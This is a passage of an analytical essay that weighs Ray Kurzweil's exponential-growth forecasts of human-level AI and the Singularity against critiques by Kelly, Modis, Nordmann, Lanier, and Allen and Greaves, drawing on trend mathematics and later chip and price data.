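# Critiques of exponential-growth forecasts of technology: Ray Kurzweil and his critics

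## What Kurzweil forecast and how he derived it

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who forecasts technology by extending exponential trends, especially the growth in how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029. He places what he calls the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, around 2045. Critics have challenged both dates for two decades. Some reject his data, others dispute his step from fast computers to intelligent ones, and others disagree with his account of what such machines would be.

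Kurzweil came to forecasting from product design. Rodney Brooks, then director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, introduced him at a debate there by listing a computer-composed piano piece on television in 1965, reading machines, music synthesizers and a National Medal of Technology (transcript: KurzweilAI, *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*, 2006). Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so in the 1970s he began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, to design for the components that would exist at launch. Planning this way a few years ahead is ordinary engineering prudence, but his forecasts apply the same method over decades.

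Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended with a forecast that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence before 2050. He followed it with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which contains the most compact version of his argument, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The publisher of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) credits the 1999 and 2005 books with the first prediction of human-level AI by 2029.

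### What the two dates mean

Kurzweil's test for 2029 is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human being. He considers the test hard because he thinks a machine needs a command of human emotion to pass. At the MIT debate he recalled that AI experts at a Stanford conference on his 1999 book had expected success to take hundreds of years, and that answers to a poll at a 2006 conference, held fifty years after the field's founding meeting, had centred on fifty more years. He had kept his own date of 2029. He has sometimes made a stronger forecast, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as claiming that an AI will by 2029 "do everything that any human being can do". That is a different standard because it includes physical tasks, which a conversation cannot test.

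The word "singularity" predates Kurzweil's use of it. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, and in 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge tied the word to greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil uses it more broadly, and *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticizes his sense as vaguer. He means the stretch of an exponential curve that looks vertical to the people living through it, though nothing becomes infinite. His forecast for 2045, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines.

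### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If x₀ is its starting value and T its doubling time, then after a time t

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

or equivalently x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and T = ln 2 / r. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by about a thousand and thirty by about a billion. Kurzweil's parable is a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees pads on less than 1% of the water, goes on holiday for a few weeks, and comes home to a covered lake and dead fish, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128.

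Growth in a real lake stops at the shore. The logistic curve, or S-curve, includes such a ceiling:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling and t₀ is the time when the quantity reaches half of K. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly exponential. When the quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, it is 1% below the pure exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below. Early data therefore contain very little information about where the ceiling lies, or whether there is one, and much of the quarrel over Kurzweil's charts stems from this.

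### The law of accelerating returns

The best-known exponential in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore of Intel stated it in that form in the mid-1970s. Kurzweil's argument does not depend on it. He treats it as a single S-curve in a longer series, and in 2001 he expected it to end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide.

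Kurzweil tracks price-performance, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, in constant dollars. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines use five successive technologies, which Kurzweil lists in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) as electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes and keep the vacuum. He argues that the pressure to find a successor rises as a technology nears its limits, and that the successive S-curves together form one continuing exponential. His candidate for the sixth technology was three-dimensional circuitry.

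Critics answer that exponential growth always ends when some resource runs short, as food and space did for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on resources that do not run short in the same way, namely its own previous products, human ingenuity and changing markets. He grants that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but places that limit beyond this century. His reply makes an earlier ceiling less likely but does not rule one out, because one technology's S-curve can level off without another technology to replace it. The evidence for expecting a fifth transition between technologies is the four that have already happened.

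Kurzweil explains the pattern with his law of accelerating returns. He argues that technological progress feeds on itself, so it grows exponentially, and that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers used computers that settled many details of the next design. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it.

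Kurzweil applies the law beyond computers, to biological evolution and to technology as a whole. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He reaches that total if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches at its end: 20 years of progress, then 40, then 80, up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Smooth doubling gives closer to 15,000. Neither figure has a clear unit, since progress has no accepted measure comparable to calculations per second. He supports this wider claim with charts of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, on which both axes are logarithmic. Yet in his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, which answers the writer Kevin Kelly, he rejects any attempt to extend such a chart into the future. He writes that only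 a plot with a linear time axis permits that, so his dated forecasts must rest on the computing curve.

### The equations

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model, which Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book, restates as differential equations. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. The model has two assumptions:

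V = aW

dW/dt = bV

More knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster. Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge already there, and the solution is exponential:

W = W₀ · e^(abt)

Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, arguing that innovations multiply one another's effects instead of adding up. He gives less support to the second, although the shape of the growth curve depends on it. Suppose that knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W^p. Growth is exponential only if p equals 1. If p is one half, because each advance makes the next one harder to find, knowledge grows only as the square of time. If p is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil considers this case and rejects it because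 finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge.

His data, however, showed something faster than steady growth. By his count the price-performance of computing doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. To account for the shortening he brings in N, the total spending on computation, which itself grows exponentially at a rate g:

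N = N₀ · e^(gt)

dW/dt = bNV = abN₀ · e^(gt) · W

The growth rate of knowledge is now abN₀ · e^(gt), which rises with spending instead of staying fixed. Each time spending doubles, the doubling time of knowledge halves. The solution, if W₀ is the knowledge at time zero, is

W = W₀ · exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential. (The formula that Kurzweil printed in 2001 under that name has only the square of time in its exponent. It outruns an ordinary exponential, but the 2005 version is the true double one.)

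Under the model's assumptions, rising spending does produce faster-than-exponential growth, but the equations, taken literally, predict much more acceleration than Kurzweil's chart shows. In this model, cutting the doubling time from three years to one requires at most a tripling of spending. Spending on computers rose far more than that over the twentieth century, and Kurzweil puts it at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005. The equations are best read as an illustration of how feedback could produce such a curve.

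For actual dates he uses a separate formula, which he fitted to the twentieth-century machines. With S as calculations per second per $1,000,

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

where 3.4 is his ratio 20.40/6.00. Working it out for a few years gives the following.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
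| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | about 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | about 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The acceleration matters much more for the distant dates than for the near ones. If growth had kept the pace that the formula gives for 2000, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2026, only three years later than Kurzweil forecast, but it would not buy 10²⁶ until about 2066. He also relied on acceleration when he told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that information technology would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years would give a factor of only 34 million.

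### From a hardware curve to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil needs an estimate of what the brain computes to turn calculations per second into a date for human-level AI. In the 2001 essay, he multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2005 appendix, he uses 10¹⁶, which he considers enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and gives about 10¹⁹ for a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023.

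Kurzweil's forecast can tolerate thousandfold differences between estimates of the computation required, which is one of the argument's strengths. Because the projected growth is so steep, he reckons that an error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by about nine years, and a factor of a million by about seventeen. This holds only while the growth continues, and nine years still matters when the target is 2029. If the requirement is 10¹⁹ calculations per second, the hardware date moves to about 2031. The projection also makes a less visible assumption by counting, from 2000 onward, a simpler kind of calculation that a neural network needs, which Kurzweil takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional one. He estimates that this adjustment brings the date forward by roughly six years.

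Kurzweil has always said that cheap hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. He expects the software to come mainly from studying the brain. Researchers would scan it at ever finer resolution, build working models of one region after another, and apply the methods they find to machines. His standard example is Lloyd Watts, who turned neurobiologists' findings about more than a dozen regions of the auditory system into a program that could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil also takes the small size of the human genome as a sign that the brain's basic design is of manageable complexity. In 2001 he called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years; in 2006 he said twenty. These forecasts put the software between 2026 and 2031, a little after the hardware and in a range that includes 2029.

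Kurzweil derived the hardware date from a fitted formula, but no equation in the essay or the appendix yields the software date, 2029. He based it on his judgement that brain science is itself an information technology, with scanning resolution and data that double every year. He reports a much slower pace for ordinary software, estimating in 2001 that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year.

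The date for the Singularity depends more directly on the curve. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, a capacity that $1,000 buys around 2049 under the formula. Kurzweil cites yearly spending of a trillion dollars, or a billion times $1,000, so one year's purchases would have a billion times the computing capacity of all human brains together. He forecasts a multiplication of that size for 2045, a few years earlier than the formula gives, though growth in spending could close part of the gap. But the calculation covers only computing capacity, and calling the result intelligence assumes that the software problem was solved long before.

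### The genome project and the charge of linear thinking

Kurzweil's favourite evidence that experts misjudge such curves is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all human DNA in fifteen years. Biochemists had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it, and many thought the goal absurd. He told the MIT audience that the project had done only 1% of the work halfway through. It still finished on time, because the amount of genetic data doubled every year.

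A project that has read 1% in seven and a half years will, at that average pace, need more than 740 years for the rest. If the total doubles yearly, it goes from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% and then 128%, so the project finishes in the seventh year. Doubling also fits the first half, since seven doublings take one ten-thousandth, or 0.01%, to 1.28%. The sceptics had the facts right but assumed linear progress. Kurzweil's retellings differ on how wrong they were (a century in one, hundreds of years in another, thousands in a third), but the differences don't affect his point.

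It is unclear how far the genome example applies to AI. The genome has about three billion letters, so everyone could calculate what 1% of it was and tell when the work would be finished. There is no known total for the brain's workings, so nobody can say what percentage neuroscientists now understand or how much they would understand after seven doublings.

Kurzweil draws on cases like this one for his usual charge against critics, which is that they hold an "intuitive linear" view of history. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so people assume that the recent pace will continue. He thinks specialists are especially prone to this because they focus on the difficulties of their current problem and forget that they will have better tools for the next one. At one debate, a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed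 that they would take a hundred years at the present rate of progress, but said that progress would accelerate enough to produce them in twenty-five. He also recognises the opposite mistake of expecting exponential growth to arrive all at once, and cites the internet share bubble of the late 1990s as an example. His charge is fair against critics who accept that growth is exponential but forget to account for it, but it assumes the point in dispute when a critic doubts that the relevant quantity is growing exponentially at all.

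Most later critics are of that second sort, and they attack different steps. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticizes his curves as cherry-picked. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, focused on the software. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he thought a detailed scientific understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045. Brooks questions how long exponentials last and how quickly people adopt a working technology. The computer scientist David Gelernter could imagine powerfully intelligent software, but not conscious software. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that the Singularity was the right thing to worry about.

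## Whether the historical curves support the forecast

One of Kurzweil's milestone charts, early in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present. Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with most of the book, noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before publication. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

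### A curve without a knee

The technology writer Kevin Kelly built a general objection on Drum's extended chart. In his 2006 Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argued that a chart of this kind puts the singularity at whatever date the chart is drawn, so Benjamin Franklin could have made one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was arriving then.

For example, if someone picked events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them would be 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time that remained until today, so the points form a straight line on two logarithmic axes. If the pattern continued, the next gaps would be nine years, then eleven months, then about a month, and infinitely many events would fit in before today. A historian in 1800 who picked events at the same distances from 1800 would have drawn the same line.

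Kelly goes too far when he writes that any log-log graph will show a singularity at the present. Events spaced ten years apart would give a horizontal line, and gaps that shrank exponentially would give a curve. The chart is therefore some evidence of acceleration, if its list of events is fair. But it can't be used to predict a date, because whoever draws it sets the date by choosing where to start counting backwards.

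Kelly makes a similar complaint about ordinary exponential curves on a linear time axis. Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of such a curve, the stage at which growth becomes explosive, and places the present near it. With a doubling time T, however,

x(t + s) = 2^(s/T) · x(t)

so moving along the curve by s years has the same effect as changing the vertical scale. No stretch of the curve differs in shape from any other. The physicist Theodore Modis, in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), plots one exponential at four scales, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whom the blog post *singularity is near* (2005) quotes, pointed out that anyone who redraws the graph five years later will find that the knee has moved forward by five years.

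Kurzweil replied to Kelly in May 2006. He rejected Drum's extension of the chart but conceded that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere. He explained that he uses "singularity" to mean something like the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past, and not a point where anything becomes infinite. He argued that the importance of the growth depends on the level it has reached. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and this growth changed ordinary life even though the curve had the same shape.

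This answers Kelly's geometric objection. A threshold that comes from outside the chart, such as Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a human brain, stays the same when someone redraws the chart, and a growing quantity crosses it in a definite year. But the curve gives only the date of the crossing. The claim that human life changes once computing reaches that threshold needs separate evidence. In the Arpanet's case, people recognised the important level afterwards, and nobody could have worked it out from the node counts alone.

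The event horizon is also an odd metaphor for Kurzweil's purposes. According to general relativity, someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special while crossing the horizon. Kelly similarly argues, in his last point, that people inside a great transition do not perceive it, just as the first people to talk did not remark on the fact. Kurzweil ends by agreeing that the singularity is not a discrete event. Kelly reposted his essay twenty years later with a note in which he still calls the singularity an illusion.

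### Choosing the milestones

The data behind Kurzweil's milestone charts came from two articles by Modis, who became one of his harshest critics. Modis had collected fourteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe, and he acknowledges their flaws. One list reached him without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar covered the whole period with dates. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, and then claimed to have fifteen independent sources.

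The trend depends on which events are chosen. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann compares his lifetime with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. He was born in 1956 and counts little of comparable weight besides the computer and the contraceptive pill, so he concludes that progress has slowed. His list is no more objective than Kurzweil's. Neither man offers a rule for deciding what to include, and the history of invention is long enough to support either conclusion.

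Modis nevertheless made his own forecast from the data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he describes how he merged 302 entries into 28 milestones, the last of which combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome and dates from about 1995. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, with importance I, then the change that milestone i brings is

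ΔCᵢ = I / Δtᵢ

where Δtᵢ is the number of years until milestone i + 1. He then fitted two curves to these values. One was an exponential. The other was the bell-shaped rate of growth of a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, peaks when the logistic is halfway to its ceiling, and falls again.

The fitted bell curve peaks in the mid-1990s. In 2006 Modis put the peak at the 27th milestone, the cluster around DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy that he dates to about 1950. The two placements are close, because the change he assigns to a milestone covers the years up to the next one. The next milestones come in 2033, 2078 and 2146 on the bell curve, but in 2009, 2015 and 2018 on the exponential, which has one every six days by 2022.

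The logistic fits the data only slightly better than the exponential, and Modis himself calls this a weak argument. He gives more weight to the lack of new milestones since then. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that an exponential trend would have produced three by 2018, but none had appeared. This is evidence against extending the milestone curve, though Kurzweil did not derive his 2029 or 2045 forecasts from it.

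Modis's own predicted date now looks doubtful. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI as the latest milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet. If it dates from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it came 27 years after the Internet, about midway between the 14 years predicted by the exponential and the 38 predicted by the logistic. Modis (2026) still finds that the milestones fit a bell-shaped curve and expects the pace of change to slow soon. But his forecast is hard to test because he also decides which events count as milestones.

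He raises a deeper doubt in an afterthought to the 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones beside the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He thinks people's greater knowledge of recent events could by itself explain why milestones crowd near the present, in which case neither his bell curve nor Kurzweil's acceleration would be a finding about history.

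### Exponential or logistic

The computing curve is better evidence, because calculations per second can be measured. But it too could be the early part of a logistic curve, and the difference from an exponential appears late. For example, one quantity might start at 1 and double every year, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000, so that after t years it equals 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)).

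| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, the exponential and logistic curves differ by 3%, which is less than the scatter in any real record of computer prices. Raising the logistic curve's ceiling from 1,000 to one million would change its five-year value only from 31 to 32. With the ceiling at 1,000, the difference is obvious by year ten, but growth has already slowed considerably by then.

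Modis holds that all natural growth is logistic, so an exponential is always the beginning of an S-curve, and that even a series of S-curves like Kurzweil's has a ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves together formed one larger S-curve that levelled off. Kurzweil also accepts an ultimate limit, so the disagreement is about how far away it is.

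Modis estimates how much growth remains after the knee of a curve. He looks at cases in which people began to speak of an explosion, such as American oil production and world population, and estimates how far along its eventual S-curve each process was at that moment. His 2012 estimate is between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for at most a fourteenfold increase. In 2006 he had allowed a factor of just under 100 and concluded that computing power would never pass 10²⁵ operations per second even if Kurzweil's trend held until 2045, whereas Kurzweil expects 10⁵⁰ or more.

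I find no good way to defend this estimate on Modis's own terms, since he had just shown that an exponential has no knee.

He places the knees by eye, and for world population the knee falls at either 8% or 28% of the ceiling, depending on whether the explosion began in the seventeenth century or around 1950. His fitted ceilings vary even more. Population data for the twentieth century give a ceiling of 9 billion people, while data since the time of Christ give 1,750 billion by the year 2700, plus or minus 75%. He also forecast that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off for a time at 33% of the population, but by 2023 about two-thirds of the whole world was online. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting methods, warns that accuracy drops sharply when a forecaster assumes the wrong curve, and this applies to logistic curves as much as to exponential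 ones.

Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's statistics is stronger. Kurzweil prints the correlation coefficient R² on his charts as a sign of a good fit, but two straight lines correlate perfectly even if one is steep and the other nearly flat. Modis instead used chi-square, which adds up the distances between curve and data. He applied it to American economic output, which Kurzweil treats as exponential. The exponential curve scored 3,250 and the logistic curve 1,112, with a lower score meaning a closer fit.

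Ceilings can also come from demand. Modis expects people to stop wanting faster computers long before computers reach their physical limits, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. Rodney Brooks makes a similar point using the memory of successive iPods. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld, in *Yes, But* (2015), suggests that growth usually reaches its limits around the time the public notices it and hopes and fears run highest. He thought AI had reached that stage in 2015, which was much too early, since the length of the tasks AI systems can complete kept growing exponentially for years afterwards.

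### Two data points and a straight line

Nordmann's main example is communication between brains and computers. In 2002 a person could send a computer 2 bits a minute using only brain signals. By 2006 the rate was 40 bits a minute, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

A twentyfold rise in four years is a doubling every eleven months, but a growth rate based on two measurements can give almost any date. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, or roughly 7,700 bits a minute at Nordmann's eight bits a letter. If the trend had continued at exactly that rate, it would have reached the speed of conversation in about 2013 and been nearly 200 times faster by 2020.

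In 2023 a Stanford team reported an implant that let a woman with motor neurone disease communicate at 62 words a minute, and a San Francisco team reported 78 words a minute for a woman paralysed by a stroke. Both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong with a vocabulary of a thousand words or more. So three years after the forecast date, the best result was about half the speed of conversation. The rate had doubled roughly every two and a half years since 2006, which is fast but far slower than the extrapolation required.

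Nordmann thought the extrapolators ignored an obstacle, the great concentration that a user needed to send each bit. The implants of 2023 largely avoid it. They pick up the signals with which the brain tries to move the lips, tongue and jaw, so the user simply tries to speak. Researchers got past the limit of one method by switching to another, much as Kurzweil would expect, but the earlier curve did not indicate when they would switch.

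### How well extrapolation has worked

Individual examples can't show how reliable trend extrapolation is in general, because each side can choose examples that favor it. The best evidence comes from a systematic test by the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer and the economist François Lafond. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), they collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible past date, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and projected it up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

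Their model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a steady drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

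The τ in the second bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more in longer-range forecasts. The actual errors grew with time as the formula predicts but were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next.

For horizons of up to eleven years, they found no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they had less data for those horizons. The result supports Kurzweil's method, because it shows that a simple trend line, fitted without knowledge of the underlying technology, gives useful forecasts with predictable errors. They also cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, as he claims.

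Their error formula can also be applied to computing. In their data, the price of a transistor fell by about 39% a year. Using all 37 yearly changes on record and allowing for persistent shocks, the central forecast is a 22,000-fold fall in price over twenty years, with a 95% range that extends by a factor of about 37 in each direction. Within that range, the price could reach the forecast level up to seven years early or late, whereas Kurzweil gives single years for his forecasts.

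Several features of the test limit how much it supports Kurzweil's forecasts. Farmer and Lafond dropped the technologies that had not improved, such as nuclear electricity, but a forecaster at the start of a record would not have known which ones those were. About three-quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and only four are hardware. The longest horizon in the main test is 20 years, whereas Kurzweil, publishing in 2005, was looking 24 years ahead to 2029 and 40 years ahead to 2045. Farmer and Lafond also tested forecasts of unit costs, and correctly forecasting the price of a calculation does not establish what people will manage to do with it.

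A richer model would not necessarily help much either. Wright's law, the main alternative to a time trend, links falling costs to cumulative production. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Chips and computing prices since the forecasts

Kurzweil and Modis both made forecasts about chips, which can now be checked against later developments. Modis expected in 2012 that the number of transistors on a processor would grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. His latest data point was Intel's Poulson, with 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, a somewhat larger chip, had 80 billion in 2022, or 26 times as many. Kurzweil expected a change to three-dimensional circuitry by 2019, but this has happened only in part. Manufacturers now stack memory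 chips, but processors in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits.

Progress on each piece of silicon has nonetheless slowed. Nvidia's next flagship, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, split evenly between two pieces of silicon. Each piece has 104 billion, a gain of 30% in two years, compared with the 100% expected under Moore's law. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production with its newest process late in 2025 and advertises that it fits about 15% more transistors into a given area than the previous process. Nordmann had pointed out that Moore's law held partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. The spending continues, but it now produces smaller gains in density.

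Kurzweil's price-performance formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale that January for $1,999, or a little over $1,000 in 2000 dollars, performs up to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ simple four-bit operations per second by the company's most generous count. Adjusted for price, that is about a sixteenth of the formula's figure. In conventional 32-bit arithmetic, the card falls short by a factor of about 500. These gaps amount to a delay of only four to eight years, which is a respectable result for a forecast made in 2001.

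The recent rate of improvement is less favourable to Kurzweil's forecast. The card's predecessor went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, and at equal numerical precision the two perform almost the same number of calculations per dollar. The newer card's advertised advantage comes mainly from using four-bit numbers instead of eight-bit ones, and engineers can halve that length only twice more before they reach a single bit. Two cards are weak evidence of a technical ceiling, especially since list prices also reflect what buyers will pay during an AI boom, but the results are consistent with the beginning of one.

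## Paul Allen and Mark Greaves on software and the complexity brake

Even if the price of a calculation keeps falling as Kurzweil expects, somebody still has to find the programs that turn cheap calculations into intelligence. Critics were complaining about software well before Paul Allen took up the subject. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that people hardly get better at writing software as their machines get faster.

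### Lanier's objection and Kurzweil's first answer

Lanier used his own laptop as an example. Around 1990, his machine took about an hour to index its files for searching. His laptop in 2000 was larger and faster in every respect, yet it had to run overnight to do the same job, partly because disks had grown faster than the connections that carry data to and from them.

His more fundamental reason was that many useful algorithms take much more than twice as long when the problem doubles in size. If a computer becomes a million times faster, a program whose running time is proportional to the size of the problem, n, can handle a problem a million times larger. If the running time grows as n², the problem can be only a thousand times larger. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the computer can add only about 20 to n, so even exponential growth in hardware speed can give users very little.

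Lanier worried most about what he called brittleness. "Software breaks before it bends", he wrote, and as a program grows, its programmers spend more time on small incompatibilities between parts that other people wrote for other purposes. He granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these difficulties without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". In a postscript on Kurzweil, he denied that such achievements were inexorably speeding up. Edge's *The Central Metaphor of Everything?* makes a slightly different distinction, that Moore's law applies to things with simple interfaces to their surroundings but not to things with complicated ones.

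In his 2001 answer, Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that delays persist because users keep asking for more functions. As an example of progress, he compared a 1985 speech recognition program, which cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and could not follow continuous speech, with a 2001 program that cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and could. Multiplying the fall in price by the growth in vocabulary gives a 10,000-fold improvement in sixteen years. But computers had also improved, by about 4,700 times per dollar on Kurzweil's own formula, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the software.

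Kurzweil comes close to conceding Lanier's point in his figures for programming. He judged that three or four people could now do in a few months what took a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. This is roughly consistent with his estimate that programmers' productivity doubles every six years. At that rate, productivity grows by a factor of 32 over thirty years, compared with a factor of a billion for processors.

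But Kurzweil expected programmers to use methods taken from the brain and techniques such as neural networks, which adjust themselves to data, rather than write out intelligence line by line. He argued that a self-adjusting system can become very complex without the brittleness of hand-written rules. He thought the software would be ready around 2030, about a decade after the hardware.

### The argument of "The Singularity Isn't Near"

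Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave the software objection its best-known form in October 2011, in an MIT Technology Review article whose title played on the title of Kurzweil's book. The article appeared in the run-up to that year's Singularity Summit in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Allen was familiar with brain research, having founded an institute for it in Seattle in 2003. He and Greaves allowed that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming".

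AI Impacts later set out most of Allen and Greaves's reasoning in numbered steps. The version below adds their opening point about the status of Kurzweil's law, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes.

1. Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns are generalisations about past progress. They are not physical laws, and they hold only until they stop holding.
2. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster hardware.
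3. That software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
4. Brain science is unlikely to provide the understanding by 2045, because discovery is irregular and becomes harder as it goes on.
5. Duplicating a brain requires knowledge of how its parts behave, and scientists have little of it.
6. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and it does not appear to be improving exponentially.

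Allen and Greaves therefore considered human-level AI by 2045 unlikely. Kurzweil agreed that software was needed, and their remark about physical laws does little to settle the dispute, because a trend can last a long time without a law behind it. The dispute depends mainly on whether the ways of developing that software are as slow as Allen and Greaves claimed.

Allen and Greaves's list of routes to human-level AI is complete only because "from scratch" covers every method that nobody has thought of yet. To rule out that route, they needed a reason that applied to unknown methods as well as known ones. Their reason was that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". If so, there is really only one route, and the date of human-level AI depends on how quickly people come to understand the mind.

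### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves thought that this understanding would come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. In the brain, researchers find more variation between neurons the closer they look. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) highlighted the passage about this variation.

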